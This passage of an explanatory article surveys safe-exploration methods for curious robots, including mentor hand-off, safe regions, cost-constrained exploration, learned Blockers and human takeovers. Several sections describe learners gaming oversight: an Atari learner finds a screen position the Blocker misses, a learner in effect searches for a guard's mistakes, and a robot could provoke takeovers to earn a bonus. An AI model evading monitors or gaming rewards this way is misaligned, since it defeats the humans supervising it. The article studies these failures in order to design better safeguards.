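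The theorem covers any event, not just destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person that capacity, as staff at mental hospitals know. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, whose opportunities for self-destruction may continue but become too rare to fill any fixed share of their time.

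For the arm on its table, "the glass breaks" is also an event. The technician can make that event inaccessible by taking the glass away, a much better outcome than the word "incapacitated" suggests.

The theorem is about reward in general, but it applies to some agents that closely resemble curious robots. Cohen and colleagues discuss three designs known to be asymptotically optimal. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking the largest expected change in their beliefs, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that *DREAMer-VXS* used as a curiosity reward. The third, the Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly picks one of the worlds it considers possible and acts for a while as if it were the real one. All three end up destroyed or incapacitated, even in environments where the No Heaven assumption fails.

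### How far the proof reaches

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up on asymptotic optimality, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which that is the right decision. At every step, their agent chooses between two actions. The familiar one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

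Always choosing the familiar action is worth 0.5. The alternative is to try the other action once at the start, and to keep choosing it only if it pays. That is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

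$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should permanently stop exploring, even though it may be missing a better reward. In this example, the agent loses only one step's reward when a try fails. If a failed try destroyed the agent, ending all future reward, even the first try would be worth only 0.25, so the agent should never explore.

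An agent of this kind is called Bayesian because it assigns a probability to each possible world and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. In a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter asked why Cohen and his co-authors hadn't simply recommended Bayesian agents. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its starting probabilities, and that almost any policy is optimal for some choice of them. That seems right to me for robots, because somebody still has to choose the starting probabilities, and doing so amounts to judging how dangerous the workshop is.

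Another commenter objected that the theorem covers worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which nobody needs to prepare for. Cohen agreed that an agent that knew its true environment could follow the best policy for it, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection has some force for a robot arm, because the lemma works only if the agent takes seriously the possibility that a sixth reach over the table edge might bring very high reward, and an engineer can rule that out from the start.

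The theorem also does not specify how long destruction will take. If the risk on try $n$ is 0.1% divided by $n$, the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it would take a number of tries more than 400 digits long to reach a 63% chance of destruction. A robot that runs for five years may never get near the limit in the proof.

The theorem shows that no method of exploring can be both safe and thorough in every possible world, though it doesn't show that a particular robot will wreck itself. A safe robot therefore has to start with some knowledge of its own world, and Cohen and colleagues expect this to remain true as AI advances. As one commenter observed, toddlers are in a similar position. Left alone, they would investigate electrical sockets, traffic and poisonous plants, but with protection they explore well enough to become capable adults.

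### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen advises in the forum that a person or some other trusted entity should explore for the agent, because exploration isn't safe. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that works this way. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who chooses the action. The mentor has to avoid disasters but doesn't have to be good at the task.

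The difficult part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about how the mentor behaves, and it estimates how much a spell of mentoring would change them. Its probability of handing over at a given step is

$$\beta = \sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is Mentee's estimate, made $k$ steps ago, of the information it would gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it requests mentoring. The fractions add up to 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 1. Including recent estimates as well as the current one keeps the probability high long enough for $m$ steps of mentoring to have a chance to finish.

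Cohen and colleagues proved that $\beta$ falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. It stops asking once it has little left to learn from the mentor.

Mentee was tested in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Other cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in only about 7% of steps.

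However, Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. When Mentee acts on its own, it may generalise badly from what it has learned and enter a trap. It asks for help when it expects to learn something, which may not be when it is in danger.

They also compare mentoring with having a person block dangerous actions as they come up. They prefer blocking if the person can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with a robot that is otherwise doing well. But some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person would never perform them, and might not recognise them when the robot did. A mentor protects against these sequences while in control, whereas a person at a kill switch has to spot them in time.

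### Growing a safe region

A robot can also explore on its own if it stays where it has good evidence of safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm based on this idea. It assumes a finite set of states and a robot that knows where each action leads. Each state has a safety value that the robot can measure only by visiting that state, and the robot must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold $h$.

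The robot starts with at least one state that it knows is safe. It also knows a limit $L$ on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. It then repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the safety value of every state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unvisited places from nearby measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. This gives a low estimate $l$ and a high estimate $u$.
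2. It counts a state $s$ as safe if a state $s'$ in the current safe region has enough margin to cover the distance $d(s,s')$ between them: $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$.
3. It discards any new state that it can't reach in one move from the safe region, and any state from which it has no safe way back.
4. Among the states that remain, it looks for those where a favourable measurement would let it count new states as safe. It travels to the one with the widest gap between $l$ and $u$, by the shortest safe path, and takes a measurement there.

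The robot stops when none of these gaps is wider than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a gripper is moving across a table and must stay at least 2 cm from any obstacle. The safety value is the gripper's distance from the nearest obstacle. This distance can't shrink by more than the gripper moves, so $L = 1$. If the low estimate at the gripper's position is 5 cm, everywhere within 3 cm is safe. The gripper moves 3 cm, one small step at a time, and measures again. A low estimate of 4 cm lets it go 2 cm further, while a low estimate of 2 cm stops it, even if the path ahead is clear.

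Step 4 is a form of curiosity. The robot goes where it is most uncertain, much as it would under the disagreement reward, but only inside the safe region and only where what it learns might enlarge that region.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it could safely reach, up to the tolerance, in a finite number of measurements. The designer chooses $\delta$. If it is 0.1%, the chance of failure over the whole run is at most 0.1%, however many moves the robot makes.

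SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, using height data from a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars. People can't closely supervise a rover on Mars, because it may travel 20 metres before it can get new instructions. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was set at 25 degrees. The patch included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each version of the algorithm ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe action.

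| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| No preference for measurements that might enlarge the safe region | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No check that the rover can get back | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| No safety limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random movement | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

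The rover in the third row got stuck without ever exceeding the slope limit, which matters for anyone who plans to rely on a simple list of forbidden states.

The successful test used looser settings than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues placed the low and high estimates about 1.4 standard deviations from the central one, aiming to keep each round safe rather than the whole run. The theorem's formula would have put them hundreds of standard deviations away after 100 measurements, even with a permitted failure rate of 1%, and a rover that cautious would hardly have moved. They also had to tune the Gaussian process by hand to make the exploration safe and useful. The experiment is good evidence that the method works on this terrain, but the proof doesn't cover the rover they tested.

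### Curiosity inside a safety limit

SafeMDP needs a list of states, and an arm with seven joints has far too many to list. ActSafe, from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, judges entire policies instead. Its designers define a cost for whatever they want to prevent, such as 1 for each collision, and a budget $d$ for the expected cost of an episode. The robot learns a world model that reports its own uncertainty $\sigma$ about each prediction. Before each episode, the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

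$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert \sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f}\, J_c(\pi,f) \le d$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if the world works as model $f$ predicts, and $f$ ranges over every model that fits the data so far.

The first part of the formula is a curiosity reward, which sends the robot where its world model is least certain. The second part uses the same uncertainty to rule out any policy that would cause too much harm under even one plausible model. As the robot learns more about the policies it is already allowed to try, fewer models remain plausible, the worst forecast improves, and more policies become available. After a fixed number of episodes, the robot drops the curiosity reward and pursues its task under the same limit. This limit is stricter than an impact penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

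As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two standard simulated problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a Gaussian process as the world model. ActSafe never broke the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the model's central prediction did break them, as did an existing curiosity algorithm called OPAX. Because ActSafe explored more cautiously, it earned less reward on the task afterwards.

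For simulated robots that learned from camera images, As and colleagues used a group of neural networks as the world model and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. ActSafe broke the limits much less than earlier methods, and in three harder tasks where reward was rare, it exceeded the limit only once. But a neural network that has seen no data can't usefully predict what is safe, so every run began with 200,000 steps of data collection with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this phase to a supervised setting. On a physical robot making 20 decisions a second, it would take nearly three hours, and somebody would have to stand by.

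The budget also has to be set carefully, because it limits an average. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot destroys itself and 0 otherwise. A budget of 0.001 then allows a 0.1% chance of destruction in every episode, which means a 63% chance over 1,000 episodes. Whoever sets the budget has to know how many episodes the robot will run.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Engineers often have a policy that is safe but not very good, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback. In their algorithm, SOOPER, a new policy proposes each action, and the robot carries it out only if

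$$c_{\text{so far}} + \gamma^{t}\, Q(s,a) < d$$

Here $c_{\text{so far}}$ is the cost the robot has already incurred in the episode, and $\gamma^t$ discounts later costs. $Q(s,a)$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, with a penalty added wherever the world model is uncertain. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

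Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4 of it. An action with a forecast of 5 goes ahead, while one with a forecast of 7 triggers the takeover. A human supervisor could do the same job, and engineers have trained systems to copy a supervisor's interventions.

The new policy trains inside the world model, where dangerous actions cause no harm. An imagined run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers wherever it can safely do better. It also receives a curiosity reward when the model's predictions are uncertain. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER combines the task and curiosity rewards from the start, and Wendl and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it loses during learning.

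In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used a cautious policy trained in a world that behaved slightly differently from the one where the robot then had to learn. It stayed within its safety limit throughout learning in all five, and did as well as or better than any competing method that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER was then tested on a physical remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

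The race car is the best evidence so far that these methods work outside a simulator. But it had advantages that a curiosity-driven arm would lack. Its three hazards were stationary and known in advance, and its designers had already trained a safe policy in a simulator based on the car's physics. The car also learned in episodes and was reset for each one. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an unsolved problem, along with guarantees that apply to particular states rather than to average cost.

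### When actions don't go as planned

SafeMDP assumes that an action always has the same result, but real rovers skid, and a bottle that a robot pushes may slide or tip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to random outcomes by making its checks stricter. The robot may head for a new state only if every state it could end up in by accident is safe too. For example, a rover that slips sideways one time in ten when it tries to move forward may go forward only if the state to the side is also safe. The robot must also have a way back from every state it might land in, and that way back must work however often it slips.

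This guarantee holds for a finite grid. For continuous movement, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement of a safe way back, because tracking the safe region exactly would take too much computation. The robot should still avoid unsafe states, but it may get stuck.

Shinde and colleagues also apply the method to a robot that must push past bottles that look identical but differ in weight and friction. Tipping a bottle too far counts as unsafe. The robot learns how each bottle responds, works out which movements are safe for each one, and makes only those that are safe for all of them. Moving a bottle can shrink the safe region, so a route that was open may close behind the robot. They assume that bottles don't affect one another's safety. Their evaluation includes eight simulated maps with hazards such as craters and quicksand, and demonstrations on a physical arm.

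In Shinde and colleagues' method, a robot that gets stuck or finds nothing new that counts as safe can narrow its safety margins by 1% at a time until it finds something, down to a set minimum. They suggest that the robot could report this to a user before it moves, or could narrow the margins automatically. Reporting is clearly better for a curious robot, because it will sooner or later run out of new things it can safely explore, and it shouldn't reduce its margins without telling anyone.

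### What someone has to know beforehand

Each method replaces constant watching with knowledge that somebody supplies in advance, and each fails in its own way if that knowledge is wrong.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What can happen if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | A mentor who avoids disasters and behaves in a way Mentee considers possible | The mentor causes the accident, or Mentee misjudges when to ask |
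| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | A safe start, the result of every action, a limit on how fast safety changes | The robot treats a state just past a sudden drop as safe |
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | Some safe policies, a cost for every kind of harm, a world model that knows when it is uncertain | An overconfident model approves a harmful policy |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A policy that is safe from wherever it takes over, plus a cost and a world model as for ActSafe | The takeover comes too late or makes things worse |
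| Safe Stochastic Explorer (Shinde and colleagues) | A safe start, the probability of every result, a limit on how fast safety changes | The robot slips into a state it had considered out of reach |

The limit $L$ on how fast safety changes works well for clearance, which shrinks only as fast as the arm moves. But contact force rises too abruptly for any useful value of $L$. This is a particular problem for a curious arm, because a touch-based curiosity reward encourages it to make contact.

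World models can also misjudge their own uncertainty. If several models make the same wrong forecast, as they could for the sliding block, ActSafe would treat their agreement as low uncertainty. The robot would then have no incentive to explore the block, which is harmless enough, but it would also not be cautious around it.

We can use these requirements to sort the hazard list for the example arm. The arm can learn to stay clear of the table, its own mounting and the limits of its joints, because these don't move and its joint sensors can measure how close it is. The glass is a borderline case. If the camera locates it reliably, the arm can treat it as an obstacle, but only until a block knocks it somewhere else, so it's simpler to take the glass off the table.

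The technician meets almost none of the requirements for a hazard the arm can avoid on its own. A position that was safe a second ago may not be safe now, nobody can supply the probabilities of a person's next movement, and the arm can't sense when it has hurt someone. An engineer could have the arm stop whenever anyone comes within reach, but that takes a separate sensor and a preprogrammed rule. Otherwise, somebody has to watch whenever a person is near the arm, and also during the first few hours of learning, when the world model has too little data to estimate its own uncertainty reliably.

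## Choosing between safeguarding and labelled data

The person standing beside the example arm is safeguarding it, which means watching the robot as it acts and preventing or stopping actions that would do harm. Machine-learning researchers usually use "supervision" to mean providing labelled data. Somebody marks examples with the right answer, such as "glass" or "block" on a thousand photographs, and the learner adjusts until its answers match.

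A curious robot can learn without labels because each new sensor reading shows what its world model should have predicted. But the reading comes only after the robot has acted, and it doesn't show whether the robot should have acted that way. A robot that needs no labels may therefore still need a person beside it all day. A photo classifier, by contrast, may need a million labels, but once people have supplied them it can train unattended.

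### A kitchen robot "without any supervision"

"Supervision" can mean safeguarding a robot or giving it labelled data, so claims about curious robots are easy to misread. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) put a seven-jointed Franka arm in front of two toy kitchens, each about a metre high, wide and deep, and reported that it learned to perform useful tasks "without any supervision".

ALAN, which controlled the robot arm, received two rewards. One grew with the visible change in the scene since the start of the attempt, excluding the arm, which a neural network masked from the image. The other grew with the disagreement among forecasts of that change. An earlier curiosity method, LEXA, spent much of its time learning to predict the arm because the arm filled so much of the camera image. ALAN got no reward for predicting the arm, so it interacted with the objects instead.

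The robot made 100 to 150 attempts at each of six objects, with 20 steps per attempt. Mendonca and colleagues then tested it on four of the objects by showing it a photograph of the result they wanted. In ten trials per task, it opened the cabinet ten times, the shelf eight times and the fridge seven times, and picked up the knife six times. LEXA opened the cabinet twice and failed every trial of the other three tasks.

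The claim is nearly right in the machine-learning sense, because nobody labelled a correct action for the arm or wrote a reward for any task, though the arm did use an object detector that other researchers had trained on labelled pictures to find where to start. But people also chose which object each run would explore, took the goal photographs and judged which attempts had achieved something interesting. They stepped in when the knife or the pan had fallen and the arm couldn't put it back, or "for safety reasons".

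Mendonca and colleagues don't say how many of these interventions there were or what the safety reasons were. Some were probably needed because the robot had succeeded, since unhooking the pan from its hanger counted as an achievement and a fallen pan was a reason to send somebody in. Anyone planning to copy the experiment needs to know that somebody was available to intervene, but the description of the setup mentions this in only one sentence.

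### How the two jobs differ

| | Labelled-data supervision | Safeguarding |
|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | Before training or between rounds of it | While the robot moves, before the harm happens |
| What does the signal say? | The right answer | With a stop, only "not that"; with a takeover, also one action the person preferred |
| Do errors average out? | Mostly, because many correct labels outweigh a few wrong ones | No, each missed danger does its own damage |
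| Can someone undo a mistake? | Yes, by correcting the label and retraining | Often not |
| What happens when the person leaves? | The trained model keeps working | The protection ends unless something replaces it |

An error rate that is very good for a classifier may still be too high for a safeguard. An arm that makes 20 decisions a second gets through 100,000 actions in about 83 minutes. A classifier that sorts those actions into safe and dangerous with 99.9% accuracy makes 100 mistakes, and if it is the only guard between the arm and a technician, one of those mistakes may be fatal.

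A guard should also be judged by the share of dangerous actions it misses, rather than by its accuracy. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 actions are dangerous. A guard that blocks nothing is right 99.9% of the time, and so is a guard that blocks all 100 dangerous actions along with 100 harmless ones, but the first lets every dangerous action through. To have a 99% chance of catching all 100, a guard can miss no more than about one dangerous action in 10,000, assuming that its misses are independent. Showing with 95% confidence that it is that reliable would require testing it on about 30,000 dangerous actions and seeing no misses.

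In practice, a guard has to accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss. Each false alarm reduces a curious robot's exploration by stopping it from trying something safe.

### Turning a person's blocks into labels

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, combined the two jobs. In their scheme, a person guards the learner for a few hours, and the person's decisions become labelled data for a classifier that takes over the guarding. It works like this:

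1. The learner proposes an action.
2. If the person considers the action catastrophic, they send a safe action in its place, and the learner receives a penalty.
3. The system records the situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier, the Blocker, trains on these records. Once it does well on records held back from its training, the person leaves and the Blocker guards the learner from then on.

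Nobody has to define a catastrophe in advance. It is whatever the person would not accept even from a beginner.

They tried the scheme on three Atari games and invented a catastrophe for each. Two of the researchers acted as the guard, watching every frame for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then guarded the learner for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

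| Game | Catastrophe | With no oversight | With a person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The learner still became good at Pong and Space Invaders, so the blocking did not ruin its training. But Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Many accidents with a robot arm also cannot be averted at the last moment. Once a glass is tipping over the edge of the table, for example, the arm cannot save it.

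Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which punishes catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most the learner could earn in a whole game, so that causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. This greatly reduced catastrophes compared with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

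They found the reason in Pong, where they took a learner that had mastered the game under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted the forbidden move. With learning switched on, it did so about once in 80 games. With learning switched off and the randomness removed from its choices, it never did. While learning continued, the probability that its policy gave to the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The network forgot the danger as it learned other things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Without a guard, it would have had to cause a catastrophe to relearn the danger. SelMo's arm lost old skills in much the same way, and there is no reason to think that a network retains caution longer than skill.

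The Blocker for Pong stopped every catastrophe by several learners that were not used in its training, including one that the researchers had trained to enter the forbidden zone.

The results in Road Runner were worse. Learners in that game tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them replay part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames. Then the learner found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. The death rate became almost as high as with no oversight.

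Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a large improvement for 20 minutes' work, but at the new rate there would still be about 1,600 deaths in another 16 million frames.

A few wrong labels would hardly have mattered in ordinary labelled data, but here the learner tried one action after another and collected a reward whenever it got past the Blocker, so it was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes. Curiosity should make this worse, because the Blocker has the fewest labels for the unfamiliar situations that a curious robot seeks out, though Saunders and colleagues did not test a curious learner.

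A Blocker also needs examples of danger, and these take time to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker has to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. A learner that was already careful, attempting one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, would have kept the person there for 110 days. They suggest using learners that explore aggressively at the start, so that the dangerous examples come early. A curious robot would suit that role, except that on hardware each example is a near miss that somebody has to catch in time, and nobody can slow the arm's fall to the speed of a person's reactions.

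Nine years later, researchers are still trying to automate the human supervisor's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to give control back. A human can still take over as an external safety backstop, which seems wise given the earlier failures in Road Runner.

### What a robot can learn from a takeover

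In most recent work on physical robot arms, the supervisor takes over and steers for a while. This gives the robot more information than blocking an action, because it shows an alternative, but researchers disagree about how far the robot should trust that alternative. The robots in these experiments receive a reward for completing a task and explore mostly through randomness in their actions, so the results only partly apply to curiosity-driven robots.

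Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat a takeover much like a demonstration. Their system, HIL-SERL, keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in one store and the robot's own experience in another, and draws half of each training batch from each store. The operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a small controller that moves in all directions, and the steps recorded during a takeover go into both stores, as *UniIntervene++* notes. If the first store holds 2,500 steps and the second 25,000, the system trains on each takeover step 11 times as often as on a step the robot took alone.

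HIL-SERL reached nearly perfect success on almost all of its tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, its success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and it completed tasks 1.8 times as fast. It also used labelled data, since the reward came from a classifier trained to recognise a finished task. A low-level controller provided part of the safeguarding by limiting the arm's motion during contact, whatever the policy or the operator was doing.

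Giving takeovers this much weight makes sense if people take over well, but often they don't. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. After a typical corrective action, the arm needed about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as it would have after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from its goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's proposed action in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

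Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, respond by trusting people only where they are consistent. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model to the supervisor's actions, which gives an average action $\beta(s)$ for each state and a spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$ around it. The robot then maximises its reward while keeping its own action $\pi(s)$ close to the supervisor's:

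$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\, \sigma_\beta(s)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that sets how tight the limit is. Where the supervisor's actions vary twice as much, the robot may stray twice as far. People are consistent when they pick up a decorative knot, for example, and inconsistent when they try to get its loop over a small hook, so the robot copies them for the pick-up and works out the hook largely for itself.

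SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. After about an hour, SiLRI could hang the knot every time, while HIL-SERL never managed it unaided. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, started well on the knot, but its success rate fell to 40% as more clumsy takeovers entered its data. However, the spread of a supervisor's corrections measures only consistency, so a supervisor who makes the same mistake every time would look trustworthy.

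A takeover can also count as a preference: the person's action $a_p$ was better than the action $a_w$ that the robot had proposed. In Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, training adjusts the robot's current action $a$ to reduce

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

which moves it towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. Here $\beta(s)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and its target depends on a learned forecast $Q$ of the reward that will follow each action:

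$$\beta_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,a))}}$$

If both actions look equally good, the target is 0.5. Success is worth 1, so the target would be about 0.73 if the person's action seemed certain to succeed and the robot's certain to fail, and about 0.27 in the opposite case. As the robot gets better than its supervisor, the supervisor's old corrections lose influence.

Mo and colleagues compared several of these methods on a Franka arm. The table gives success rates after training, with nobody helping.

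| Method | How it treats a takeover | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | An action to copy | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | A demonstration | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | Advice, trusted where it is consistent | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | A preference over the robot's own action | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The arm has to press the bell from above, because a push from the side may tip it over. Without the preference term, the arm learned to reach the bell quickly but often slid sideways near the button. The preference term can add information about safety that the takeovers contained and the task reward did not.

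Teegavarapu and colleagues take the remaining option and use takeovers to guide exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus $b$ to the task reward at each step of a takeover, much as a curiosity reward would. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the person tried, but the robot can drop that behaviour if it doesn't lead to task reward. The bonus fades by itself as takeovers become rarer.

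There is an obvious trap here, because a robot that earns a bonus for takeovers might learn to provoke them. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, a takeover lasts 20 steps and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. The blunder that brought the person in could then be worth up to 1.8, while finishing the task is worth 1. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two forecasts of future reward. The one that guides the policy learns from the target

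$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ the discount, and $Q_{\text{task}}$ the other forecast, which has never seen a bonus. A takeover step therefore looks attractive, but the steps leading up to it do not. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed this separation, success rates fell as they raised the bonus. (Stops that bring no bonus also change what a robot seeks, in less obvious ways.)

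On three tasks with a real Franka arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL was also used to improve a two-armed robot that had already learned from demonstrations. The robot then put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the same learner without the bonus never completed the task. Training took 17 takeovers with the bonus and 36 without it.

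These figures come from the inventors of each method, and HIL-SERL does far better in its own paper than in anyone else's. Zhao and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that earlier experiments moved objects less than 10 cm, while theirs moved them up to 30 cm and left the gripper's rotation free, so the robot had much more to explore. Copying people without question does seem to be the weakest approach. The results provide little evidence about safeguarding, because SiLRI, OHP-RL and Q-OIL were all judged on success, speed and the amount of human help, none of which counts the dangerous moves that a supervisor failed to stop.

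### When teaching and guarding need different timing

A good teacher often waits. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake made the robot dependent on help, so they wrote a procedure for their operators:

- Take over completely for the first three to five episodes and finish the task each time.
- After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode runs out of time.
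- If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier next time, at the point where the trouble began.
- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The second rule would be negligent if the supervisor's main job were safeguarding. It was acceptable here because the arm could not leave a box-shaped region that the researchers had set for each task, typically 10 to 40 cm along a side, and there was nothing precious inside. These limits provided much of the protection, so the supervisor was free to teach.

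Without such a limit, a supervisor who has got used to teaching may act too late. In a study of eight people, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. Single bad actions predicted takeovers much less well. A rule based on these stalls caught 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, but most of its alarms were false. Participants stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. The arm was simulated, so they had nothing to protect, and people might behave differently next to a real one. Still, a habit of waiting for a stall is dangerous, because an arm that is about to hit somebody may still be getting closer to its goal.

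A robot driven only by curiosity has no task to complete, so its supervisor can't use slow progress as a cue and has to judge each movement by what it might lead to.

The two jobs also call for different movements. An operator who is guarding moves the arm away from danger by the shortest route, while one who is teaching moves it back on course for the goal. Mo and colleagues tested how well a robot learns from the guarding kind of movement. In the sandbag task, they had the operator move the arm to a safe region at every takeover, instead of back near the right path as usual. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Treating takeovers as preferences limited the drop, because a takeover still shows that the robot's action was wrong even when the operator's movement doesn't advance the task.

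Recording why each takeover happened, perhaps with a second button or a note afterwards, would make it possible to keep emergency takeovers out of the data that the robot copies. They can still be used to train a Blocker, which needs exactly those examples. This is better than asking guards to make more instructive rescues, because someone who has half a second to keep a gripper off a colleague's hand should not be thinking about data quality.

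### Suggestions

People can also influence a curious robot without labelling anything or stopping it. In *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, Thomaz and Breazeal built this kind of influence into Leonardo, an expressive robot with 65 movable joints. Leonardo had drives for novelty and mastery. When something unfamiliar happened, the robot could set itself the task of repeating it. It practised the tasks it knew when its confidence in them was low, and explored when things were dull.

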